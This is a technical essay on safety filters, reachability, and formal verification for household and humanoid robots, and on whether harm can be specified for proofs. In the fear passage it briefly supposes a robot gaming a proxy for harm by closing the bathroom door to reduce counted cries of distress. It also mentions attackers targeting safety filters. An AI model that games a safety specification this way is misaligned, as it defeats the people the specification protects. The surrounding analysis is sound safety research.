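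Let u be the robot's acceleration, with negative values for braking. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, so the rate of change of h is

ḣ = −v − vu/a = −v(1 + u/a)

With full braking (u = −a), the bracket is zero and h stays constant. A robot on the boundary (h = 0) therefore stays on it and stops just short of the person. Any weaker braking would make h negative, so the filter can allow only full braking there.

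A filter that did nothing until h reached zero and then braked fully would be safe in this model, but very abrupt. The usual condition is more gradual:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the person, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If α(h) = ch for some constant c, then h can never drop below its starting value times e^(−ct), which is always positive. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it.

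The filter makes the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies the condition. In symbols, it chooses the u that minimizes

(u − u_policy)² subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h)

For the braking robot, u may therefore be at most a(ch/v − 1). With a speed of 1.5 metres per second, braking of 3 metres per second squared and c = 2 per second, the limit at a distance of 1.5 metres is +1.5, so the robot may still speed up a little. At 1 metre, the limit is −0.5, and the filter imposes gentle braking even if the policy commands acceleration. At 0.375 metres, h is zero and the limit is −3, which is full braking.

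Inside the safe set, the filter never requires more than full braking, so the robot can always meet its requirement. A barrier function is valid only if the robot can always do this. The distance alone, h = d, would not be valid. Its rate of change is −v regardless of the acceleration, so at a distance of 10 centimetres and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, no action would satisfy the condition.

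### How the assumptions change the distance

A real robot takes time to react, and people move. If the robot reacts after a delay τ and the person walks towards it at speed V, the robot has to start braking at a distance of

vτ + v²/(2a) + V(τ + v/a)

This is the passive-safety formula from the driving-robot proofs, without the allowance for speeding up during the delay. The table uses a delay of 0.1 seconds and a robot speed of 1.5 metres per second. The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, a standard for positioning protective equipment, as Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

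| Situation | Robot during the delay | Robot while braking | Person | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person stands still | 0.15 m | 0.375 m | 0 | 0.53 m |
| Person walks towards the robot | 0.15 m | 0.375 m | 0.96 m | 1.49 m |
| The same, on a floor that halves the braking | 0.15 m | 0.75 m | 1.76 m | 2.66 m |

If the filter assumes a dry floor and the floor is wet, the robot starts to brake 1.49 metres from the person and is still moving at almost 0.9 metres per second when it reaches them. The designer could assume a wet floor everywhere, but the robot would then have to start braking 2.66 metres from anyone approaching it, even in a dry kitchen.

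### Barrier functions, reachability and hybrid-system proofs

Before using a barrier function, engineers have to find one and prove that every state in the safe set has at least one available action that satisfies the condition. This is easy for one braking robot, but much harder for an arm with seven joints among several moving people.

Reachability analysis calculates the safe set instead of relying on a good guess. One version, named after the mathematicians Hamilton and Jacobi, starts with a margin ℓ(s) for every state s, such as the distance to the nearest person. It then solves the equation

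V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions u of V(f(s, u))}

where f(s, u) is the state that follows s after action u. The solution V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest safe set there is. For the braking robot, the best action is to brake fully, and the smallest margin is the distance left at the end, so V is exactly the h above. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, explain that V can generally serve as a barrier function.

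V takes a lot of computation to calculate for robots with many variables. With 100 values for each variable, the braking robot has 10,000 states, whereas a seven-joint arm, which has 14 variables, has 10²⁸. Neural networks can approximate V for such systems, but the approximation has no formal guarantee.

A second version of reachability analysis is fast enough to run on the robot. It calculates every place that the robot and the people could occupy, but only for the next few moments. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a filter called PACS. PACS turns the policy's action chunk into a smooth path and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path. It then compares the space the robot could occupy with the space a person could reach, given limits on the person's speed and acceleration and on the sensors' delay and error. If the two don't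 overlap before the robot has stopped, the robot may take the next step. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. The robot therefore always has a verified way to stop, provided it started with one.

Hybrid-system proofs, such as those of Mitsch and colleagues, describe the controller's decisions and the robot's continuous motion in a single model. This matters because the condition on ḣ has to hold at every instant, whereas a computer picks an action and keeps it until the next decision. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, calculate the effect for a point that moves exactly as commanded. After n steps of length Δt,

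hₙ ≥ (1 − cΔt)ⁿ h₀ − μ/(cΔt)

where μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line during one step. The last term disappears as the steps get shorter, but for any real step length h may end up slightly below zero, so the filter needs some extra distance. The hybrid-system proofs avoid this approximation by including the longest possible delay in the model from the start. They can also account for limited errors in the sensors and motors.

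A filter's software also has to be correct. Mitsch and colleagues describe an earlier project that used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that a C program correctly implements an obstacle-avoidance algorithm, but whose argument about the robot's motion was only on paper. Their own proofs cover the motion but not the C code, so the two results complement each other. They also show how to turn their proofs into monitors that run on the real robot and check whether its behaviour still fits the model. Such a monitor could detect that the floor is more slippery than the proof assumes, but perhaps too late to keep the robot from hitting someone.

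### Filters on vision-language-action models

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built one of the most complete filters for a VLA. The filter uses depth sensors to divide the space around the arm into small cubes that are either free or occupied. It then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space, so the function can serve as a barrier function. The filter applies the barrier condition to hundreds of points on the arm and on any object it is holding. To protect the surface between these points, it enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between the points.

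With 1-centimetre cubes throughout the workspace, each update took 262 milliseconds, which was too slow because a walking person covers 42 centimetres in that time. The researchers therefore used 3-centimetre cubes for most of the space and 1-centimetre cubes only around the task, which cut the update time to 8.5 milliseconds.

Adding the filter to the policy π0.5 raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2% on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles near the target or in the arm's way. Task success also rose, from 49.1% to 55.5%, because some of the prevented collisions would have ruined the task.

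In theory, a filter that covers the whole arm should prevent all collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons why some remained. The sensors never detected some obstacles, and some held objects slipped in the gripper. In other cases, the arm touched one of the simulator's invisible collision shapes and no longer moved at the commanded speed. The theorem assumes that the joints follow speed commands closely, but an arm moving at 1 metre per second that can decelerate at 5 metres per second squared travels another 10 centimetres after a command to stop.

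Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a lighter design that runs on a laptop. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names the object the arm must not touch, a detector finds it, and the program encloses it in an ellipsoid. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter tracks the hazard in the camera image and keeps these five ellipsoids away from it. In simulation, the share of episodes in which the policy displaced the hazard, even by one millimetre, fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. The share with recorded contact between robot and hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

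*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third filter, which must distinguish obstacles from the target the arm is allowed to touch. It identifies the target using an attention head, a small part of the policy network that reliably focuses on the object the arm is reaching for, and treats everything else as an obstacle. This takes less than a millisecond, but it makes the filter depend on the network it is supposed to control. If the policy reaches for the wrong object, that object may be the only one the filter doesn't protect.

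The table shows results with and without each filter. The tests and definitions differ between rows, so the results can't be used to rank the filters. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over their four groups of tasks with moving obstacles.

| Filter | Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
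| Wilkinson and colleagues | Simulation, still obstacles | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Agarwal | Simulation, mostly moving hazards | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal | Real arm, 16 runs each | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Park and colleagues | Simulation, moving obstacles | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |

These are large improvements, but a household robot that hit something in 9% of its tasks would still be unacceptable. The theorems do not predict these figures, because each test violated some of their assumptions. The barrier theorem in Agarwal assumes that the hazard stays still, the robot knows the hazard's exact shape and position, the robot starts in a safe state, and a permitted action exists at every instant. The working system estimates shapes from camera images, updates its commands 20 times a second and approximates how the arm's links move. Agarwal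 therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

Wilkinson and colleagues claim that their guarantee holds on the real robot if the sensors never underestimate the size of an obstacle and the arm follows its speed commands. In their demonstration, a Franka arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. One trial shows that the system works but gives little information about how often it fails.

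Römer and colleagues make the strongest claim about hardware, describing their work as the first provably safe use of such policies in tasks with people. In one task, a person takes green blocks from a table while the arm sorts red ones, and the arm must stop completely before contact is possible. In the other two, the arm takes blocks from a moving hand and feeds a person with a fork. Both require contact, so the filter keeps the arm's kinetic energy below the threshold for pain or injury. The proof assumes known limits on the person's speed, the measurement errors and the arm's deviation from its planned path. It also takes the injury threshold as given, and choosing that threshold is a separate problem.

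A safety filter can also check actions chosen by a person. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) put a barrier-function filter between a human operator and the arms of a Unitree G1. The operator used a virtual-reality headset to work one of two neighbouring electrical switches, and the filter kept the tool at least 5 centimetres from the other one. The operator succeeded in 10 of 12 rounds and never moved the wrong switch. On a different task in simulation, the robot completed all 9 attempts safely with the filter and 5 of 9 without it. The researchers built the model of the scene once, before the arms moved, and the robot stood in one place, so these results provide little evidence about a humanoid that walks among people.

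### People the robot misses or misplaces

If the robot doesn't detect a person, the filter calculates h without that person and may approve a movement that hits them. If the robot detects the person but may misjudge the distance by up to e metres, the designer can replace d with d − e, and the proof still holds if e is a true upper limit. A manufacturer may be able to specify such a limit for a laser scanner. For a neural network that recognizes hands in images, tests on held-out data can only show that errors above e are rare, so the guarantee for the whole system is probabilistic even though the filter's proof is deterministic.

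An error of a few centimetres in a hazard's position can weaken a safety filter. When Agarwal deliberately shifted the ellipsoid away from a still hazard, a 2.5-centimetre shift preserved 92% of the reduction in collisions and a 5-centimetre shift preserved 73%. When the hazard moved 5 centimetres and the ellipsoid stayed where it was, only 28% of the reduction remained. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that with moving obstacles, a filter that used only the obstacles' starting positions had collisions in 71% of episodes on average, only slightly fewer than the 76% without any filter.

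The robot can also protect the wrong object. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model in Agarwal's system gave the hazard a plausible but incorrect name, so the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate did not reveal these mistakes.

Some blind spots are deliberate. A robot has to ignore its own body in the sensor data, or it would try to avoid itself. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore discard measurements within a few centimetres of the arm. They also clear the map around the object the arm should pick up, since the arm could never reach it otherwise. If that object is a banana and a child grabs it at the same moment, the program could delete the child's hand from the map along with the banana.

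Corners and doorways hide people from any sensor, so a cautious filter has to assume that someone may step out at any moment. If the blind corner is 1 metre away, the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot has the braking and delay from the table, the robot may approach at no more than 1.04 metres per second. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a weaker property, passive orientation safety, for robots with a limited field of view. It makes the robot responsible only for collisions with obstacles it could have seen. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it does not protect people the robot hits outside its field of view.

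Better sensors would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions in Agarwal's experiments. In one group of tests with a moving hazard, the collision rate was 22.4% when the filter relied on images and 18.4% when the simulator gave it the hazard's exact shape and movement. The filter also doesn't guard the elbow or upper arm, and it can fail when its conditions conflict.

### When no action satisfies every condition

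Two barrier functions that are valid separately may not be valid together. Suppose an arm is between two hands, each 10 centimetres away and approaching at 0.5 metres per second. With c = 2, each gap may shrink by at most 0.2 metres per second. The arm therefore has to move right at 0.3 metres per second or more to satisfy the condition for the left hand, and left at 0.3 metres per second or more to satisfy the condition for the right hand. It can't do both, so the filter's optimization problem has no solution.

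The program still has to send some command to the motors, and the systems differ in which one they send. Agarwal's system carries out the policy's original action, so the protection disappears when the conditions are hardest to meet. The filter from Park and colleagues makes an emergency stop, and the one from Liu and colleagues holds the arm in its current position. PACS always has a braking manoeuvre that has already passed the check, so it never has to search for a new action in an emergency. This is the most convincing solution for an arm on a fixed base, although the arm may still pinch someone who pushes against it after it has stopped.

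*Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that a filter's guarantee requires correctly chosen parameters, and shows that attackers can target safety filters themselves.

### Filters learned from data

For some accidents, nobody can write down a barrier function. Nakamura and colleagues gave a robot arm the task of picking up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. An engineer can't calculate how close the arm is to causing a spill from its joint positions, so the researchers labelled images as "spilled" or "not spilled" and trained a network to measure this. They trained other networks to predict the effects of actions and to approximate the reachability function V.

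Nakamura and colleagues ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the arm spilled sweets in 62% of the trials. With the filter, it spilled none. This is strong evidence of an improvement, but 60 trials without a spill are still consistent with a true spill rate of up to 5%. They state that the filter has no formal guarantee, because it relies on learned descriptions of the scene and its physics. It protects against an accident that a proved filter can't represent, but it depends on another unverified network to do so.

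*CBF-RL* uses a safety filter only during training. In simulation, a barrier-function filter corrects a walking policy's actions, and the policy earns a higher reward if it needs fewer corrections. Yang and colleagues then ran the trained policy without the filter on a real G1, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. Removing the filter saves computation and avoids sudden corrections. But the theorem applies to filtered actions in a simplified model, and without the filter nothing forces the policy to act the same way in a new situation.

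Other systems use a network trained to approve or reject actions. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that raised average task success on a simulated benchmark from 30.8% to 37.6%. It let 2% of invalid actions through. Each check took about 184 milliseconds, during which a walking person covers 29 centimetres. Such a checker makes a policy more reliable, but it does not prove that any particular collision is impossible.

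A verifier can still prove that a learned barrier function is valid, as with the certificates for small controllers, but so far only for systems with a few variables.

### Caution that stops useful work

A robot that never moves satisfies most safety specifications. In Agarwal's tests with still hazards, adding the filter for the gripper, wrist and forearm raised the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed the task from 1.5% to 21.9%. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter lowered the success rate from 49.5% to 39% on a group of tasks that vary the object the arm has to handle. In some of these failures, the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the policy then tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch.

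Römer and colleagues explain that learned policies perform poorly when a filter corrects their actions because they are trained on demonstrations in which no filter was active. If a filter pushes the arm sideways around a person, the cameras show a situation that never occurred in training, and the policy's next actions may make no sense. PACS therefore only slows or stops the arm along the policy's planned path. In simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the policy succeeded 91% of the time without protection, 69% to 72% with PACS, and 4% with a barrier-function filter that could push the arm off its path.

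The 4% comes from one barrier-function design on three tasks, and Wilkinson and colleagues show that another design can improve success. Their filter treats the policy's actions as a path to follow and returns the arm to that path when the way is clear. A filter's effect on success therefore depends on how it corrects the policy's actions.

In the experiment with the bag of sweets, one filter did nothing until the predicted danger crossed a threshold, then handed control to a separate safety policy. It prevented every spill, but the arm lifted the bag in only 38% of the trials. A smoother filter, which made small corrections earlier, also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%.

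For some tasks, no amount of smoothness is enough. A robot that has to stop 1.49 metres from anyone who approaches can't hand them a snack. For such tasks, the designer has to replace "no contact while moving" with a limit on speed, force or energy, as Römer and colleagues did for feeding. Proofs can also help rule out caution that makes a robot useless, such as never moving. Mitsch and colleagues prove that their driving robot can still reach its waypoints and cross intersections under stated conditions. Nobody has a comparable proof that a filtered VLA will finish its household tasks.

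### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

The braking example relies on full braking being always possible and always safe. Conventional industrial machines have an even simpler option. When someone opens a gate or presses the emergency stop, heavy switches called contactors cut the power, and the machine comes to rest. Standing still without power is its safe state, a condition it can enter without causing harm. It needs no software, sensors or electricity to stay there.

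A walking humanoid needs its motors and balancing software running even to stand still, so it falls over when it loses power and can injure anyone within reach. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this difference from ordinary machines the "fail-passive gap". In a Siemens example for ordinary machines, the two contactors that cut the power have an estimated dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in about 690 million hours. The equivalent component in a humanoid is its balancing policy, and nobody has established such a rate for it.

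An experiment with a Unitree G1 robot in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres tested how much of the problem conventional safety equipment can solve. If a person crosses a light curtain, a row of infrared beams along the open side, a safety-rated controller sends a wireless stop command. The robot also stops if it loses the connection. Engineers can evaluate this equipment with established methods up to the point where the command reaches the robot. The robot's response then depends on its balancing software and on an ordinary computer without a safety rating.

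The robot takes 0.3 to 1 second to come to a balanced stop, while the curtain, the controller and the wireless link together normally need about a tenth of a second. Ding and colleagues put the worst total at about 1.1 seconds, in which a person covers 1.76 metres at the standard walking speed. Their total appears to use the normal wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the delay reached the 192 milliseconds that the system allows before it treats the connection as lost, the total would be 1.27 seconds and the distance 2.03 metres. Both distances are longer than the short side of the work area, even without counting the robot's own movement.

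The team interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standing position in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%.

A humanoid robot can fall if it stops too abruptly. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Whether it can stop safely therefore depends on its posture, momentum and foot positions as well as its speed and its distance from a person, and a valid safe set would have to include all of them.

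Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, tried to learn this set from simulation. They recorded a G1 carrying objects from one place to another, simulated an emergency stop from many moments in the recordings, and noted whether the robot reached a stable position without falling or hitting anything. They then trained a network to predict the outcome from the robot's current state. Such a monitor could trigger a stop before the robot enters a state where it can no longer stop safely.

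On recordings from five new runs of the real robot, the monitor detected 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail. It also wrongly rejected 30% of the states from which a stop would succeed, so a robot that followed it would often stop unnecessarily. A wheeled robot needs more room to stop on a slippery floor, but the humanoid's monitor did worst in simulation when friction was higher than usual. Its detection rate fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because feet that can't slip at all make the robot tip over when it stops suddenly.

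Sun, Pan and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet a demanding industrial reliability class because a stricter threshold raised its detection rate in simulation above 99%. That threshold also rejected 38% of the safe states. More importantly, a detection rate on simulated examples doesn't measure the rate of dangerous failures per hour on a real robot. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, write that the monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide an argument that an assessor could certify. Until such an argument exists, they recommend limiting the robot's walking speed and using physical measures to protect people from a fall.

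## Can harm and the physical world be described well enough for a proof?

Safety filters mostly guard against collisions, partly because a collision is easy to define as the moment when the distance between two bodies reaches zero. A household robot can hurt people in many other ways, and a proof can exclude only those that someone has defined. Engineers can define harms that depend on a measurable quantity, such as the temperature of water or the force of a push. Nobody has yet defined fear or neglect in a way a computer could check in every situation. Researchers disagree about how much safety comes from excluding only the harms that can be defined, and about whether any model of a real home is accurate enough for a proof to mean much.

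### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general framework for such proofs. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It has to cover every future effect that matters for safety, and where it is uncertain it should allow for too many possibilities, not too few.
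- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

A proof claim usually has the form "system S, in environment E, under assumptions A, meets specification P." The world model supplies E and A, and the verifier provides the proof. The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier may check each output instead of the network that produced it.

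Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The table shows some of the levels.

| Component | A weak version | A stronger version | The strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
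| Specification (levels 0–7) | 2: plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | 4: logical formulas in which neural networks recognize some of the concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 8: a search that would eventually cover every input, with a known limit on what it has missed so far | 10: a proved limit on the probability of failure, short enough for a person to read |

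The learned video simulators that some developers use to test robots would be level 1 world models. The framework requires a verifier of level 8 or higher for a strong guarantee, which may be probabilistic.

One of the paper's examples is a robot that helps people who need support at home. Its specification requires it to clean, fetch things, move safely around people and ensure that no harm comes to them. The example doesn't define harm, and elsewhere Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the concept is vague and has controversial edge cases.

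### Machines that check a proof before they act

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that physical machines can and should carry proofs of this kind. They are concerned with AI far more intelligent than people, and with people who use such AI maliciously. Testing offers little protection against such adversaries, but an AI "can't do what's provably impossible", however intelligent it becomes.

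Tegmark and Omohundro's main tool is the provable contract, secure hardware that allows an action only if it complies with a formal specification. For example, a robot's software might have to send a bath tap a proof that the water will stay below a certain temperature. A chip in the tap would check the proof and open the valve only if it was valid. This would work even if the robot's software was untrustworthy, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for general mathematical proofs that is only 300 lines of code long.

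They also argue that safety without a proof is an illusion, based on Kurt Gödel's theorem that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that since a computer has finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, some violation of it must exist, and a sufficiently capable attacker may find it. This is a good argument about a computer program, whose rules are completely known. In a bathroom, however, a missing proof shows only that the axioms permit an accident, and the axioms may omit a fact that makes the accident impossible. A related problem, which Tegmark and Omohundro list as open, is to limit the errors that arise from treating a physical system as a computation and to work out what those errors mean for its behaviour.

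### A hot bath for a frail person

Suppose a daughter tells a robot to run a hot bath for her frail mother. A human carer would know without being told not to scald, frighten or neglect the mother, but a verifier needs that rule stated as conditions it can calculate.

Scalding is the easiest part. Suppose a nurse sets a limit of 41°C (all figures in this example are illustrative). If a share f of the water comes from the hot tap, the temperature of the mixture is

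T = f × T_hot + (1 − f) × T_cold

The robot may know only that the hot supply is between 55°C and 65°C and the cold supply between 5°C and 15°C. In the worst case, T is 15 + 50f, so f can be at most 0.52. This gives a valid proof, but on a day when both supplies are at their coldest, the bath would reach only 31°C. With a thermometer accurate to half a degree, the robot can instead aim for a reading of 40.5°C. The proof then assumes that the thermometer is this accurate and that the water is well mixed, since the water near the tap may be hotter than the water around the sensor.

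Someone also has to choose the limit. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which is checking whether engineers built the system right, from validation, which is checking whether they built the right system. A proof that the water never exceeds 41°C is verification. If the mother's skin is unusually sensitive, the proof is still correct but the limit is wrong, much like the transposed SSH key that passed every proof.

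An engineer can also limit contact force, for example by requiring that no part of the robot press on a person with more than 50 newtons. But if a 50-kilogram person slips, holding her up takes about 490 newtons, so a robot that obeys the limit can't catch her. The engineer could add an exception for falls, but the robot would then have to recognize a fall, and a mistake would allow it to grab her with almost ten times the force the limit normally permits.

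Fear has no unit of measurement, so an engineer would have to use proxies, such as requiring the robot to announce itself, approach from the front and move slowly near her. The engineer could prove that a controller follows these rules, but a robot that follows them may still frighten someone. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy which normally matches our judgement of harm can stop matching it once a system optimizes for the proxy. If the specification counted cries of distress, for example, the robot could lower the count by closing the bathroom door.

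Engineers can write down part of what "neglect" means, such as a rule that the robot must reach the person in its care within 30 seconds of a call. They can prove that the robot sets off whenever its software registers a call, but only tests can show how often the software misses a weak voice over running water. Other signs should also make a carer look in, such as an odd answer or an unusually long silence, and no list contains them all.

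| Clause | What engineers can prove | What they can only measure | What nobody can yet write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not scald her | The water stays at or below 41°C if the thermometer is accurate | The thermometer's error and how well the water mixes | Nothing essential, once someone has chosen the limit |
| Do not press too hard | The force stays below the limit if the motors match their description | How often the robot mistakes another movement for a fall | Every situation that justifies more force |
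| Do not frighten her | The robot moves slowly and approaches from the front, if it locates her correctly | How often people in tests report fear | What will frighten this person today |
| Do not neglect her | The robot sets off within seconds of registering a call | How often it misses a call | Every sign that she needs help |

Dalrymple and colleagues also outline a general definition of harm that could, in principle, cover all four clauses. The definition uses a causal model, a network of variables with equations that show how each variable depends on others. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and every situation has a default utility representing what is normal there. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome with a utility below the default.

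Suppose the mother slips, the robot does nothing, and she lies on the floor for an hour. This outcome has a utility of 0.2, compared with 0.7 if she had been helped. If the default is what someone with a carer can expect, say 0.6, the robot's inaction harmed her. If the default is what happens to a frail person who falls when alone, it may be 0.2, and by this definition the robot did no harm. The definition therefore works only after someone has decided what the robot owes her, which is the difficult part of defining neglect. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann gives the example of limiting the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing" alternative. A robot that does nothing can never violate such a specification, so this baseline can't be used to define neglect.

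### Whether a model can match a real bathroom

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80%. Dickson concludes that guarantees about the physical world will at best concern rough approximations over short periods.

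Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a proof can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a robot that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A robot that makes ten decisions a second during a half-hour bath takes 18,000 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is 98.2%, which allows an accident in one bath out of 56. Raising the guarantee to 99.99% requires an ε of about one in 180 million, and nobody knows how to show that a model of a bathroom is that accurate. Dickson is therefore right that the guarantee weakens quickly with time when predictions are made step by step.

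Engineers can sometimes avoid such predictions by designing the system so that a simple physical law is enough. Suppose they install a mixing valve that never lets out water above 41°C. Mixing water that is at or below 41°C can't make it hotter than that, so no part of the bath will exceed 41°C, no matter how long the bath lasts, how badly the water mixes or what the robot does with the taps. The proof assumes only that the valve works and that nothing else, such as a kettle of boiling water, heats the bath.

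Tegmark and Omohundro recommend a similar strategy for software. They would use AI to discover how to do a task, then have it write conventional code with a proof, so that the finished machine doesn't run a neural network. This seems feasible for a tap but is much less certain for handing someone a towel, which is hard to program without a learned policy.

Dickson next objects that even perfect laws of physics are useless for prediction without accurate data about the starting state. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, so complete data about a person is far out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and suggest estimating the missing facts cautiously from observations. In the bathroom, the missing facts may be ordinary ones, such as soap on the floor or a new medicine that makes the mother faint. A proof that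 she won't fall would have to account for both, though neither matters to the proof about the valve.

When engineers don't know a fact, they can assume the worst by using a conservative bound. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for human behaviour. The world model lists everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier checks every possibility. Stopping-distance proofs already do this when they cover a person walking in any direction at any speed up to a maximum.

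For fear, the same method gives a useless result. If the model allows that any movement might frighten the mother, the only robot that meets the specification is one that stays away from her. If the model excludes some of her reactions, someone has to justify excluding them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and other critics by a co-author of the framework, makes the same point, asking how anyone could produce a valid worst-case model of human psychology. The mixing valve and the stopping-distance proofs show that worst-case models can be both valid and useful, so another commenter there goes too far in dismissing that idea as "risible".

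Dickson also writes that most advocates of the framework hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the framework doesn't rely on this, since a specification can limit the probability of harm. The reply is correct about Dalrymple and colleagues, but Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, set the more ambitious goal of making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics".

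### Where the difficulty goes

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks many papers promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

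Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. They add that a world model may be much simpler than the behaviour it helps to check. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a program that plays chess well.

Moving the problem helps if it becomes easier. The proof about the bath water moves the question from a neural network with billions of numbers to a valve that a plumber can test with a thermometer. A proof that the robot never frightens the mother would depend on a model of her mind, which is at least as hard to check as the network.

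A limit on contact force is more like the valve. The proof requires the strength of the motors and the dimensions of the arm, which engineers can measure in a workshop, but not a complete physical model of the bathroom or the mother's medical history. The objections from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds therefore barely weaken a narrow claim about force, but for now they defeat a broad claim that the robot will do no harm.

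One of Dickson's objections does apply to the narrow claim. A proof describes a design, so the buyer has to know that the machine in the bathroom matches that design, including the motors and the wiring. Dickson argues that this requires intensive and continuous physical inspection, which is harder for a humanoid with dozens of motors than for a simple valve.

AI may not remove these difficulties soon. Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, which it has since done, but saw little evidence that it would help describe the world.

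### Limits on force, speed and energy built into hardware

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Let O be the truth about whether a situation is harmful, and R the verdict of a written rule. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the truth is before anyone consults the rule. The mutual information I(O; R) measures how much of this uncertainty the rule removes. Young's theorem is that for an ambiguous concept such as harm,

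I(O; R) < H(O)

For example, if half of all situations are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit. A rule that misjudges 10% of harmful situations and 10% of harmless ones provides only 0.53 bits.

The theorem doesn't show how large the gap is, and it treats both kinds of error alike. A rule that forbids everything provides no information about harm, but a robot that obeys it won't hit anyone. A rule can therefore be incomplete and still prevent a particular harm, as long as it errs by forbidding too much, as the mixing valve does.

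Young's remedy, which has the same logic, is for hardware to limit a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, just as a circuit breaker trips at a certain current. The torque of an electric motor is roughly proportional to its current, so a circuit that limits the current also limits how hard a joint can push. If a joint can produce at most 30 newton-metres, a hand 60 centimetres away can press with at most 30/0.6 = 50 newtons, but a part of the arm only 20 centimetres from the joint can press with 150. To limit that part to 50 newtons as well, the designer has to reduce the torque to 10 newton-metres, and the hand can then lift less than 2 kilograms, even ignoring the weight of the arm.

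These figures apply to slow pressing. In a collision, the robot's kinetic energy also matters. This energy is ½mv², where m is the mass and v the speed, and dividing it by the robot's stopping distance gives the average force. Young gives no figures, so the table uses two invented robots, each of which hits a person with its whole mass and stops within 2 centimetres.

| | Light robot, 25 kg | Heavy robot, 100 kg |
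|---|---|---|
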